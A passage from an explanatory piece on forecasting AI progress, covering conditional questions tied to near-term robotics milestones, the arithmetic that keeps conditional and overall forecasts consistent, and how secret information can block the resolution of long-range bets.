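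Nobody will know the answer for years. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding conditional questions and milestones 6 to 24 months away. For example, the forecaster could give a 20% chance that by the end of 2027 a world-model planner can clear and wash the dishes in nine out of ten unfamiliar kitchens. The forecaster could also say that, if this happened, they would lower their 40% for language models to 30%.

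That commits them to a third number. The two possible later forecasts have to average out to the present one, so if the planner fails, the 40% has to rise to 42.5%:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 42.5% = 40%

If the forecaster would stay at 40% whatever happened in the kitchens, progress in robotics isn't part of their reasoning, and readers would learn this in advance. A series of such questions would also produce a track record within a few years. That record would be an imperfect guide to the 2035 forecast, but it would at least cover the same subject.

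Even a well-written question can fail if the necessary information is secret, a problem Open Philanthropy considers especially common for long-range forecasts. If someone had bet in 2025 that a transformer would be the first AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, the judges would now have to wait for OpenAI to publish the design of its Navier–Stokes model, or cancel the bet.
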